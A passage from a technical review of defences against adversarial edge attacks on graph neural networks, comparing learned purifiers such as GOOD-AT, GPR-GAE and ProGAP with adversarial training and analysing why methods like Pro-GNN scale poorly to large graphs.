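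In *Avoiding Structural Pitfalls*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that badly chosen edge edits can backfire and misrepresent the graph. Their method, GOAT, edits only the features. They train a small added network to generate the changes, rewarding consistent representations across different samples of the test graph. The evidence that leaving out edge edits helps is weak. With a GCN, GOAT and GTrans were within about one point of each other on all six datasets. Across four types of GNN, GOAT was significantly better than GTrans in only three of 24 comparisons. But the similar scores suggest that edge edits contribute little under distribution shift, which fits Jiang and colleagues' finding on ogbn-arxiv.

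Other methods adapt the model as well as the graph, or instead of it. According to *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2024), GraphCTA builds on GTrans by alternately adapting the model and the graph, each time using the latest version of the other. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GraphCTA ranked behind GTrans on average for all four types of GNN. *Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes LLM-TTT, which uses a language model to predict the classes of some test nodes from their text, then adapts the GNN to these predictions. The same predictions could in principle replace the training labels that GTrans relied on in the attack experiment, and an attacker who changed only edges would not affect them.

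The tests of these later methods add little evidence about how they perform under attack. Jiang and colleagues tested GrapHoST on graphs with up to 25% of the edges deleted and as many false ones added, and it did better than a GCN did on the unaltered graph. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on Cora, which they called a structural attack, and GOAT improved accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points. Both tests changed edges at random, which is the easiest case for any defence. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests its purifier, GPR-GAE, more severely by running the PRBCD attack against the purifier and the classifier together.

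## How do purifiers learn to recognise adversarial edges?

A purifier cleans a possibly attacked graph before an ordinary classifier labels the nodes. GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD do this with fixed rules, so an attacker who knows the rule can choose edges that satisfy it. Newer purifiers learn from examples how adversarial edges differ from genuine ones. One of them, GPR-GAE, kept a classifier's accuracy on Cora at 64.2% under a strong adaptive attack, compared with 33.1% without a defence. It helped much less on ogbn-arxiv, even though the attack there was not designed to evade the purifier. Most learned purifiers also need a clean graph to train on.

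### Adversarial training, the main alternative

Adversarial training leaves the graph as it is and prepares the classifier for attacks. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

min over θ of [ max over G′ in B of Σᵢ ℓ( f_θ(G′)ᵢ, yᵢ ) ]

Here f_θ is the GNN, B is the set of graphs an attacker can reach within the budget, and ℓ is the classification loss on a labelled node i with class yᵢ. In practice, each training round attacks the current network and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked graph. Xu, Chen and colleagues used this method in 2019 with their own PGD attack.

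Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, traced most of the method's earlier gains to its use of self-training, in which a first network predicts the classes of the unlabelled nodes and the final network trains on those predictions. The test nodes were already in the training graph, so the final network learned predictions for them that came from the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues showed an extreme case with GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. Its accuracy on Cora hardly changed even under severe attacks, because it had memorised a predicted class for each node's features and could ignore the edges.

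They therefore repeated the tests in an inductive setting, where the test nodes are absent during training. The attack budget was set as a share of the test nodes' edges. These nodes made up a tenth of the graph, so a 25% budget was about 2.5% of all edges. Under an adaptive PRBCD attack of that size on Citeseer, adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 45.9% to 64.3%, but a GCN's only from 38.0% to 43.8%. A GCN has less room to adapt because it cannot change how much weight it gives to nodes at each distance.

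Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial training can also teach a network to rely too little on neighbourhoods. If a physics paper has two citations and an attacker adds ten links to biology papers, its neighbourhood looks like that of a biology paper. The network is still trained to label it "physics", so it learns to treat neighbourhoods in general as unreliable. Gosch and colleagues observed this on a small social network, where a GPRGNN trained this way almost ignored the graph. When they limited the attacker to changing at most half as many edges at each node as the node originally had, the model kept using the graph.

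Adversarial training has to balance accuracy against robustness in a single set of weights. With a purifier, the classifier can train on clean data alone, and the purifier can train on much more heavily damaged graphs without making the classifier worse.

### GOOD-AT: learning from a known attack

GOOD-AT, the method of Li and colleagues, uses an attack to produce its own training examples. It works as follows:

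1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. Attack this GCN with PGD, which yields a graph with known adversarial edges.
3. Train a small neural network, the detector, to output 1 for the adversarial edges and 0 for the original ones.
4. Repeat the attack and train another detector on the result, up to 20 times. PGD draws its final edges at random, so each detector learns from different examples.
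5. When a new graph arrives, delete every edge that at least one detector flags, and let the GCN classify the nodes.

A detector takes as input the features of both nodes joined by an edge and the GCN's class scores for both. On Cora, with 1,433 features and seven classes, that makes 2 × (1,433 + 7) = 2,880 numbers. The class scores show whether the GCN places the two papers in different subjects. An attack can distort these scores, so the detector also uses the features, which are unaltered. It learns how to combine the two, whereas GCN-Jaccard relies on word overlap alone.

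The one-vote rule catches more adversarial edges but could also delete many genuine ones. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, independently of the others, the graph would lose 18% of them. This did not happen on Cora, where accuracy on the clean graph was 84.5% with five detectors and 85.3% with 20. However, the detectors had trained on this clean graph, so they had seen every genuine edge labelled as genuine.

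The inductive test is more convincing for that reason. Li and colleagues removed the test nodes and their edges before training, then attacked those nodes with PGD. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, GOOD-AT scored 76.0%, GCN-Jaccard 70.3% and the undefended GCN 59.3%. The detectors had evidently learned something about adversarial edges that carried over to unseen nodes.

### What happens when the attacker knows the detectors?

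Li and colleagues designed two attacks with full access to the detectors. One runs PGD but replaces every edge that a detector would flag with a newly drawn one. The other adds the detectors' outputs to the attack's objective as a penalty. The table shows accuracy on Cora when the test nodes are part of the training graph.

| Edges changed | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, flagged edges replaced | GOOD-AT, detector penalty |
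|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

In the fourth column, the detectors miss every false edge, so the GCN classifies a graph that contains all of them. It still scores ten points higher than under an unrestricted attack with the same number of edges, because the edges that the detectors miss are less harmful. Li and colleagues suggest a general trade-off: the more an edge differs from genuine ones, the more damage it does and the easier it is to detect.

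They present this as a hypothesis, and it shouldn't be taken for granted, since attackers found many harmful edges that passed GCN-Jaccard's filter. A detector that uses more evidence leaves fewer such edges. But the attack that replaces flagged edges is also fairly crude, because it uses the detectors only after PGD has finished searching. The penalty lets the attacker account for the detectors during the search, so with good tuning it should do at least as much damage. It did less, so a better attack is probably possible. Pro-GNN also withstood the first adaptive attacks against it.

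GOOD-AT also did well on the attacked graphs published by Mujkanovic and colleagues, though none of them was designed to fool it. Under each set of evasion attacks on Cora, it scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on their robustness measure, where 0.61 would mean no loss of accuracy.

A detector trained on one attack might fail to recognise another. Li and colleagues tested GOOD-AT against PRBCD and a greedy variant of it, with 15% of Cora's edges changed. It scored about 82% and 83%, slightly better than under PGD. (The headings of their table are misprinted, so this reading assumes the columns follow the order in which the text names the attacks.) But all three attacks follow the gradient of a similar loss, so their edges probably resemble each other, and the test is weak evidence of how GOOD-AT would perform against an attacker who chooses edges by another method.

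### GPR-GAE: learning to restore a damaged graph

GPR-GAE, which Lee and Park introduced in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, trains by randomly damaging a clean graph and learning to undo the damage. This requires neither an attack nor class labels.

Suppose the clean graph has 5,000 edges. In each training round, GPR-GAE adds 7,500 random false edges, then removes a fifth of each kind, leaving 4,000 genuine edges and 6,000 false ones. It also gives each remaining edge a random weight, with the largest up to three times the smallest, so that the purifier learns to handle graphs with fractional weights. The training loss rewards high scores for all 5,000 genuine edges and low scores for all 7,500 false ones, including those removed.

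Random edges do much less damage than an attacker's, but most have the same basic flaw of joining unrelated nodes. Training on them also makes the purifier less specific to one attack, because only the genuine edges in the examples follow a consistent pattern.

**The multi-hop filters.** A purifier built from an ordinary GCN has a problem, because message passing makes connected nodes more alike, including nodes that only a false edge connects. Take the physics paper from the earlier example, with the value 0.1, and the biology paper with the value −0.8. Their difference is 0.9. Suppose the biology paper's genuine neighbours have the values −0.7 and −0.9. After one round of averaging over the attacked graph, the physics paper has the value −0.05 and the biology paper

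(−0.8 − 0.7 − 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = −0.575

The difference has shrunk to about 0.53, and further rounds would reduce it again, so the false edge removes part of the evidence that could be used to detect it.

GPR-GAE avoids this by keeping several descriptions of every node. Each comes from a filter of the form

H_k = γ₀·XW + γ₁·ÃXW + γ₂·Ã²XW + … + γ_k·ÃᵏXW

X is the feature matrix, W is a weight matrix, and Ã is the adjacency matrix rescaled by the number of neighbours each node has. Multiplying by Ã collects information from direct neighbours, and multiplying by Ã² collects it from two steps away. Training sets the coefficients γ separately for each filter, and they can be negative, so a filter can subtract the direct neighbours and emphasise nodes further out. GPR-GAE uses eight filters, with k from 0 to 7. The filter with k = 0 contains only the node's own features, so false edges cannot affect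 it.

Each filter produces 128 numbers per node, so a node's full description has 1,024 numbers. A small network takes the descriptions of an edge's two nodes and outputs a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the edge is genuine. The order of the nodes affects the score, so GPR-GAE scores each edge in both directions and averages the results.

In an ablation study on Citeseer, Lee and Park replaced the filters with a two-layer GCN, and accuracy under attack dropped sharply. Filters that reached only two steps also did worse than filters that reached seven.

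### Repeated purification and the convergence argument

GPR-GAE doesn't delete edges outright. It moves their weights towards the scores, then scores the reweighted graph again:

A_{t+1} = A_t + α·( f(A_t) − A_t )

A_t is the adjacency matrix after t steps, f(A_t) contains the new scores, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. If an edge has weight 1 and score 0.2, its new weight is 0.6 with α = 0.5 and 0.2 with α = 1. A weakened false edge passes on less misleading information, so the next round of scores is based on better evidence. Lee and Park use α = 1 and stop after five steps, or earlier if the weights have almost stopped changing.

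The classifier receives the fractional weights. If the physics paper's two genuine edges end up at 0.9 and the false one at 0.2, the weighted average is

(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.13

The paper is back on the physics side, although the false edge remains. GPR-GAE appears to score only the edges in the graph it receives, so, like GTrans, it cannot restore deleted ones.

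Repeated steps could in principle send the weights back and forth without end. Lee and Park prove that this cannot happen under one assumption. Near the clean graph, there has to be a constant L below 1 such that, for any two graphs A and B,

‖f(A) − f(B)‖ ≤ L·‖A − B‖

In other words, purifying two graphs brings them closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem the steps converge to a single graph A\*. Each step multiplies the distance to A\* by at most 1 − α(1 − L), which equals L when α = 1. With L = 0.4, five full steps (α = 1) leave at most about 1% of the original distance, and five half-steps (α = 0.5) leave at most about 17%.

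To check the assumption, Lee and Park drew 100 pairs of graphs with random added edges and measured the ratio of each pair's distance after purification to its distance before. The largest ratio was 0.40 on Cora and below 0.46 on every dataset. These figures are lower bounds on L, because an attacker who searches for a bad pair may find a larger ratio.

Convergence also says nothing about the quality of the result. A useless purifier that returned the same graph for every input would have L = 0 and converge in one step. What matters is how well the purifier preserves a clean graph. Suppose it moves the clean graph C by a distance δ. Then

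‖A\* − C‖ ≤ ‖f(A\*) − f(C)‖ + ‖f(C) − C‖ ≤ L·‖A\* − C‖ + δ

so the final graph lies within δ/(1 − L) of the clean one. With L = 0.4, that is 1.67δ. Training makes δ small for the training graph, but no theorem limits it for a new graph.

Repetition helped in practice. In the ablation study, a version that scored the edges only once and deleted the low-scoring ones was slightly more accurate on the clean graph but lost much more accuracy under a heavy attack.

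### How well does GPR-GAE withstand attacks?

GPR-GAE is fully differentiable, so a gradient-based attack can target the purifier and the classifier together. Lee and Park ran such an attack on Cora in an inductive setting, using the same kind of budget as Gosch and colleagues. A budget of 0.5 allows about 260 changes for 270 test nodes, or roughly one false edge per node. The table shows accuracy under adaptive PRBCD attacks.

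| Model | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| GCN, adversarially trained | 80.3% | 64.0% | 51.7% | 34.6% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| GPRGNN | 81.4% | 63.0% | 49.4% | 33.1% |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

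The purifier preserved far more accuracy than adversarial training did, without lowering accuracy on the clean graph. It also made the choice of classifier much less important. Under the heaviest attack, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was 14 points ahead of the adversarially trained GCN, but with the purifier the gap was only three points.

These results are better evidence than the early tests of Pro-GNN, because Lee and Park took the defence into account in their attack and tried eight loss functions to find the most damaging one. The attack's gradient may still be a poor guide to the effect of adding a whole edge, which would weaken the attack. PRBCD searches by making small changes to edge weights, but with α = 1 the purifier replaces each edge's weight with its score, so these changes reach the classifier only through their effect on the scores. The comparison also lacks a classifier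 that ignores the edges, so it doesn't show how much of the 64.2% depends on the repaired graph.

On three other graphs, ranging from small to large, Lee and Park also transferred PRBCD attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The results at a budget of 0.5 vary greatly between graphs:

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, attacked | GOOD-AT | GCN with GPR-GAE | Share of lost accuracy recovered by GPR-GAE |
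|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.5% | 25.3% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 89% |
| Pubmed | 75.1% | 24.1% | 68.9% | 72.0% | 94% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.8% | 33.1% | – | 42.3% | 24% |

GOOD-AT ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv. On the clean Citeseer graph it scored 68.1%, three points below the plain GCN, so its detectors seem to delete useful genuine edges that they didn't see in training.

GPR-GAE performed best of the defences tested on ogbn-arxiv, but it left most of the damage in place. The measured value of L was 0.42, about the same as on Cora, so purification probably converged just as quickly, but to a much worse graph. False edges may be harder to recognise in ogbn-arxiv because its papers have fewer features than those in the smaller graphs and belong to many more subjects, some of them closely related.

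Lee and Park did not run an adaptive attack on ogbn-arxiv, because the attacker would have to keep the purifier's calculations for every edge in memory at once. They suggest this could count as an advantage of the defence, but it is weak protection, since an attacker could use more hardware, approximate the gradient or plan the attack on a smaller part of the graph.

### ProGAP: moving a purifier to another graph

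GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE train a new purifier for each dataset. ProGAP, introduced in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026), trains a detector on one large graph and reuses it on others.

The detector resembles GOOD-AT's. It learns from PGD attacks and gives every edge the score

d = w·t + (1 − w)·s

where t comes from a small network that sees both nodes' features and their GCN representations, s is the cosine similarity of the features, and w is a learned weight. High scores indicate genuine edges. If w = 0.6, an edge with t = 0.4 and s = 0.1 scores 0.28, and ProGAP deletes it if the threshold is higher than that.

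After this first training, ProGAP freezes the detector. To make the detector's scores more useful on a new graph, ProGAP then learns prompts, which are rows of numbers that it adds to the features of certain nodes. The term comes from language models, where a prompt changes a model's output without changing its weights.

ProGAP gives prompts only to nodes that an attacker is likely to exploit. It looks for nodes with few neighbours and nodes whose features differ from their neighbours'. The cut-off for the number of neighbours is

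mean − H × standard deviation

where H is the average feature similarity across the graph's edges. With a mean of 4 neighbours, a standard deviation of 5 and H = 0.2, the cut-off is 3. ProGAP then selects the nodes that are linked mostly to such vulnerable nodes. There is one prompt for low connectivity and another for low similarity, and a node can receive both. The idea comes from Song and colleagues, whose own method has a third prompt, for nodes at the ends of edges that GOOD-AT's detectors flag.

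Training on the new graph adjusts only the prompts, their weights and the final classifier, using the known classes and confident predictions from a network that ignores the edges. ProGAP therefore doesn't need a clean copy of the graph it protects. Xue and colleagues tested it mainly against poisoning. The table shows accuracy under Metattack for detectors trained on Pubmed and on Photo, a graph of an online shop's products. GADC is a competing defence that changes how features spread through the graph.

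| Graph | Edges changed | GCN | GADC | GPR-GAE | ProGAP, from Pubmed | ProGAP, from Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0% | 73.2% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Citeseer | 25% | 57.5% | 68.9% | 65.5% | 70.9% | 68.4% |
| Citeseer | 50% | 41.2% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% |
| Cora-ML | 0% | 83.9% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| Cora-ML | 25% | 60.0% | 77.0% | 72.2% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
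| Cora-ML | 50% | 38.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% | 77.3% | 74.3% |

A detector trained on shop products protected citation graphs surprisingly well. The choice of training graph still matters, since on Citeseer the detector trained on Pubmed was about three points better than the one trained on Photo. Xue and colleagues report that ProGAP was best in 22 of 28 settings, but they count the best of three versions, and a user would have to choose one in advance.

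The comparison with GPR-GAE is doubtful. GPR-GAE scored 65.2% on the clean Citeseer graph in these tests, compared with 71.2% in the tests by Lee and Park, and its accuracy hardly changed as the attack grew. A classifier that makes little use of the edges would show the same pattern. GPR-GAE was also designed for evasion attacks, which leave the training graph clean, but these tests poison the training graph.

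ProGAP's accuracy under attack depends mostly on its detector. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, ProGAP was 77.4% accurate. Removing the detector's network lowered accuracy to 62.8%, and removing the similarity term lowered it to 65.7%, while removing either prompt lowered it by less than three points. The similarity prompt mattered more under GraD, another gradient-based attack, where removing it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 69.9%.

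In tests that Xue and colleagues describe as adaptive, ProGAP scored 71.5% on Cora under evasion attacks, compared with 59.0% for the GCN. They define an adaptive attacker as one who knows the detector and the prompts, but describe the attacks they used as "targeting classical defenses". If those attacks were transferred from other models, the results give little evidence of how ProGAP would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

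### From fixed rules to learned ones

Learned purifiers are harder to evade than fixed rules because an attacker has to satisfy many conditions at once instead of one. To pass GOOD-AT, a false edge has to look normal to up to 20 detectors that each use thousands of numbers, and the edges that managed this did about half as much harm on Cora. A learned purifier can also adapt to its data, for example by learning that dissimilar neighbours are normal on a graph where linked nodes usually differ.

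GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE both need a training graph that the user knows to be clean, because they treat all of its edges as genuine. If an attacker has already added false edges, the purifier learns to accept them. A company might have a trustworthy early version of its network, but the owner of a public citation graph cannot realistically check a million links.

Against poisoning, Li and colleagues therefore replace GOOD-AT with a form of self-training. They found that almost all of Metattack's false edges on Cora touched a training node, compared with 19% of genuine edges. Their defence predicts the classes of some test nodes from features alone, trains the GCN on those nodes and cuts the links between training and test nodes. An attacker can evade this defence by spreading the false edges evenly, but this made Metattack weaker. With 20% of the edges changed, an undefended GCN scored 66.8% against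 the evenly spread attack and 60.3% against the original.

*EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier attempt to learn from the attacked graph itself. It trains a model on many small samples of the graph and relies on most of them being clean. If one edge in 5,000 is false, a random sample of 100 edges contains a false edge only 2% of the time. If 5% of the edges are false, more than 99% of such samples contain one or more, so EDoG adds a separate search for unusual nodes and edges. It ranked a random adversarial edge as more suspicious than a random genuine one over 80% of the time. That is useful for choosing which edges to inspect, but too imprecise for deleting them automatically when false edges are rare.

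A purifier trained on a perfectly clean graph can still make mistakes, because the graph describes only the past. When researchers in two fields begin to cite each other, their first links look much like an attacker's, and a purifier trained on older papers may remove them. A purifier may also keep adversarial edges that look plausible. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSP, a purifier trained only on clean graphs. It adds noise to a graph, mostly around suspicious nodes, and then reconstructs a plausible clean version. Under the PRBCD attack on Cora, it raised accuracy from 55.6% to 75.1%. Against random edges, it was barely better than several simpler defences, and Luo and colleagues explain that many random edges look plausible enough to mislead it.

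Like Pro-GNN, all these purifiers rely on the node features being accurate. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude feature changes from their tests, and in GPR-GAE the only description of a node that false edges cannot distort consists entirely of its features.

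## Why does the cost rise so steeply with the size of the graph?

Memory and computation grow most steeply when a method treats every pair of nodes as a possible edge. ogbn-arxiv has 68 times as many nodes as Cora but about 4,600 times as many pairs, so a table with one entry per pair grows from 25 megabytes to 115 gigabytes. Pro-GNN also computes a full singular value decomposition (SVD) of this table at every update, which takes about 316,000 times as much arithmetic on ogbn-arxiv as on Cora. GTrans and GPR-GAE work only on existing edges, and ogbn-arxiv has 230 times as many edges as Cora. Their memory and computation grow far more slowly, although users must repeat part of the computation for every new graph.

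### What an ordinary GCN costs

Dense storage keeps all N² entries of an adjacency matrix, including the zeros, while sparse storage keeps only the non-zero entries and their row and column numbers. Cora's rescaled matrix Â has 12,623 non-zero entries, two for each of the graph's 5,069 edges and one for each node's link to itself. Dense storage keeps 6.2 million entries for the same graph, and 99.8% of them are zeros.

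In each layer, a GCN multiplies every node's features by a table of weights and then passes the results along the edges. For a graph with N nodes and E edges, where each node has F features before the first step and h numbers after it, that step takes N·F·h multiplications. The second step takes h multiplications for every stored entry of Â, or (2E + N)·h in total. On Cora with h = 16, the first step takes 57 million multiplications and the second takes 200,000.

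Neither formula contains N², so if a citation graph doubles in size and each paper keeps the same number of citations, the work also doubles. With dense storage, message passing alone would take N²·h multiplications, nearly all of them by zero.

The table compares these quantities, with h = 16 for the message passing. The last row gives N³, to which the computation for a full SVD is proportional.

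| | Cora | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,485 | 19,717 | 169,343 |
| Entries in sparse storage | 12,623 | 108,393 | 2.5 million |
| Entries in dense storage | 6.2 million | 389 million | 28.7 billion |
| Memory for one dense matrix | 25 MB | 1.6 GB | 115 GB |
| Message passing, sparse | 0.2 million | 1.7 million | 40 million |
| Message passing, dense | 99 million | 6.2 billion | 459 billion |
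| N³ | 15 billion | 7.7 trillion | 4,900 trillion |

The memory figures assume 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. Using 16-bit numbers or storing only half of the symmetric matrix would each halve the memory needed, but neither would change how fast it grows with the size of the graph. At four bytes per number, one dense matrix for a social network with a million users would take four terabytes.

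### Why Pro-GNN needs dense matrices

Pro-GNN starts from a sparse graph, and its l1 penalty pushes the result towards sparsity, but the steps in between use dense matrices. The gradient step needs a value for every pair of nodes, because adding a link that the attacked graph lacks may reduce the classification loss. Singular-value shrinkage then replaces zeros with non-zero values, as in the four-node example, and on a real graph it can do so for millions of pairs.

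Jin and colleagues' algorithm for Pro-GNN uses at least four N × N matrices: the learned matrix S, its gradient, and the two matrices of singular vectors from the SVD. Together they take about 100 MB for Cora, 6.2 GB for Pubmed and 459 GB for ogbn-arxiv. The public code also uses momentum, which adds another matrix of the same size.

Cora and Pubmed therefore fit on a single large graphics card, but ogbn-arxiv does not. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold four such matrices for a graph of up to about 45,000 nodes. An 80 GB card raises the limit only to about 71,000, because the maximum number of nodes grows with the square root of the memory.

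When Jin, Zhao and colleagues tested GTrans on V100 cards with 32 GB of memory, Pro-GNN ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv, as a single copy of S would have needed more than three times that much. A large server can have enough ordinary memory for all four matrices, but the time the SVD takes then becomes the obstacle.

### The price of the SVD

Standard SVD algorithms simplify a matrix one row and column at a time. Each of these N rounds can change up to N² entries, so the work is of order N³. Compared with Cora, the cost rises by a factor of

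(19,717 / 2,485)³ ≈ 500

for Pubmed and

(169,343 / 2,485)³ ≈ 316,000

for ogbn-arxiv. Sparse input doesn't help much, because the algorithm fills in the zeros as it goes, and Pro-GNN needs all the singular values in order to shrink each of them.

One SVD would be feasible on many graphs, but Pro-GNN needs a new one at every structure update. In the settings that Mujkanovic and colleagues list for Pro-GNN, training can last up to 3,000 epochs (rounds of adjusting the network's weights), with a structure update every second epoch, so it can require up to 1,500 SVDs. Training stops earlier if the results on the validation nodes don't improve for 50 epochs.

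Suppose that one SVD of Cora's matrix takes one second. If the time grows with N³, the SVDs would take:

| | One SVD | 200 SVDs | 1,500 SVDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 second | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Pubmed | 8 minutes | 28 hours | 9 days |
| ogbn-arxiv | 3.7 days | 2 years | 15 years |

These times illustrate the growth and are not measurements. Jin and colleagues completed ten runs of Pro-GNN on Pubmed at each of six attack rates, so their runs must have been much shorter than nine days. Faster hardware would shorten every time in the table by the same factor. A computer eight times as fast could handle only twice as many nodes in the same time.

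Mujkanovic and colleagues say that Pro-GNN takes a great deal of computation to train because of the nuclear norm. Leaving this term out would remove the SVD, but S would still be dense. The feature-smoothness term also requires the difference in features between every pair of nodes, since its gradient has an entry for each pair. Computing these differences takes about N²·F multiplications, which is nearly 9 billion for Cora and 3.7 trillion for ogbn-arxiv. A program can avoid much of this work by computing the differences once and reusing them, but it then has to store another N × N matrix.

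### The cost of choosing the settings

Pro-GNN's user must also choose the weights of the penalties, and each choice requires a complete training run. To test how sensitive the method is to these weights, Jin and colleagues tried nine values for the sparsity term, doubling from 0.00025 to 0.064. They also tried nine values each for the classification loss and feature smoothness, and varied the weight of the nuclear norm from 0 to 5.

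The Pro-GNN paper changed one weight at a time and reported the results only for Cora. Trying every combination of the three weights with nine values each would take 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 runs, even with the weight of the nuclear norm fixed. At 25 minutes per run, that is almost 13 days on Cora. A user would normally try far fewer combinations, but even ten trials take ten times as long as one, and on a large graph a single trial is already impractical.

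Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their experiments on GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. They expected most of them to take a few hours to reproduce, but those with Pro-GNN and GRAND to take several days on one card. These estimates include designing attacks and repeating them on five splits of the data, so they are a poor guide to the time for one training run. GRAND also leaves the edges as they are, so a defence can take a long time to evaluate even if it doesn't repair the graph.

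### GCN-SVD and GOOD-AT also run into the N × N matrix

GCN-SVD needs far less arithmetic than Pro-GNN because it computes an SVD only once and keeps few components, often between 10 and 50. Specialised algorithms can find these components by repeatedly multiplying the sparse matrix by a few columns of numbers, without computing the rest.

GCN-SVD ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv in two studies. Jin, Zhao and colleagues ran it on V100 cards, and Lee and Park ran it on an A100 card with 80 GB. Jin, Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the computationally demanding eigendecomposition, which is closely related to the SVD. But the next step is enough to explain the failure, because GCN-SVD multiplies the components back together into a dense matrix that takes 115 GB for ogbn-arxiv, whatever the rank.

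A GCN could avoid forming the large matrix by multiplying its node representations by one table of singular vectors and then by the other. At rank 50, each table has 169,343 rows and 50 columns, and the two together take only 68 MB. Some designs that need fewer computing resources rely on this kind of saving.

GOOD-AT uses dense matrices only in training, where each step of its PGD attacks needs a gradient for every pair of nodes. A step takes about N²·h operations, which on Cora with h = 16 is 155 times fewer than the N³ of an SVD.

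If each of GOOD-AT's 20 attacks took 200 steps, as in Mujkanovic and colleagues' PGD attack on a GCN, the training would need 4,000 dense gradient steps. Each step would take about 4,600 times as much computation on ogbn-arxiv as on Cora. In Lee and Park's experiments, GOOD-AT ran on Pubmed but failed on ogbn-arxiv, where one dense matrix exceeds the GPU's 80 GB of memory. They say the dense optimisation makes its training impractical on large graphs.

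Once trained, GOOD-AT is cheap to use, because its detectors look only at existing edges. Each detector in the tests by Lee and Park had 64 hidden units. On ogbn-arxiv, its input for an edge would contain two sets of 128 features and 40 class scores, or 336 numbers. Twenty detectors would then need about

20 × 336 × 64 ≈ 430,000

multiplications per edge, and about 500 billion for the whole graph. A modern graphics card can do this in about a second or less. The obstacle is therefore the way GOOD-AT makes its training examples, and an attack that handled only a block of pairs at a time would avoid it.

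### GTrans pays for every repair

GTrans keeps one flip value for each existing edge and one change for each feature of each node. For ogbn-arxiv, that is 1.2 million flip values and 22 million feature changes, instead of a value for each of 14 billion node pairs. In 32-bit numbers, the feature changes take about 87 MB and the flip values about 5 MB.

Each GTrans step runs the GNN three times, once for each version of the graph that the surrogate loss compares, and then works backwards through all three passes to find the gradient. The backward computation usually takes about twice as long as the passes themselves, so one step takes roughly as long as nine ordinary predictions. Ten steps take roughly as long as 90 predictions, and 50 steps as long as 450. This time grows with the number of nodes and edges, not with the number of node pairs.

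Even if a method only edits existing edges, comparing all pairs of nodes in the loss can make the computation grow quadratically again. GTrans's loss compares each node only with altered versions of itself, which takes two comparisons per node. Jin, Zhao and colleagues also tried a loss from AD-GCL, a contrastive method that compares all the nodes in a batch with each other. Repairing ogbn-arxiv then took 12.7 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for GTrans. They warn that large batches easily exhaust the memory and small ones slow the method down.

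Jin, Zhao and colleagues compared the time and memory used by GTrans and EERM on one V100 GPU, using the largest test graph in each dataset. EERM retrains the GNN to cope with shifted data by solving one optimisation problem inside another.

| | Cora | Photo | Elliptic | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, EERM | 25.9 s | 396.4 s | 607.9 s | – |
| Time, GTrans | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 2.6 s |
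| Memory, EERM | 2.5 GB | 10.5 GB | 12.8 GB | over 32 GB |
| Memory, GTrans | 1.4 GB | 1.5 GB | 1.3 GB | 3.9 GB |

GTrans took only nine times as long on ogbn-arxiv as on Cora. On small graphs, the GPU probably spends most of its time starting operations rather than doing arithmetic, so running time should grow more nearly in proportion to graph size on larger graphs.

EERM is not a defence against attacks, so the table doesn't show how GTrans compares with Pro-GNN. The table also seems to leave out the time to train the GNN that GTrans starts from, which was about 10 seconds on Photo according to another comparison in the same paper. With that time included, GTrans would still be about 37 times faster than EERM, rather than nearly 800 times.

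### Is GTrans's overhead negligible?

Jin, Zhao and colleagues ran GTrans for up to 20 steps to repair corrupted features and for 50 steps in the attack experiment, which is the one that matters for defence. These settings contradict their statement that GTrans takes only 5 or 10 steps in all their experiments, which is their reason for calling the extra time "negligible".

The 2.6 seconds come from the tests on shifted data. With 50 steps instead of 5 or 10, the same repair would take between 13 and 26 seconds. The GCN in the attack experiment was also wider, with three layers and 256 hidden units, versus five layers and 32 hidden units in the timed experiment. A plausible guess is that one repair under attack takes a minute or two.

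GTrans takes very little time compared with training a new model, but it is tens or hundreds of times slower than running the trained GNN once. The user can also tune it quickly. For shifted data, Jin, Zhao and colleagues list five learning rates for the features, three for the edges, three budgets and two numbers of steps, which makes 90 combinations. At 2.6 seconds each, testing them all on ogbn-arxiv would take about four minutes.

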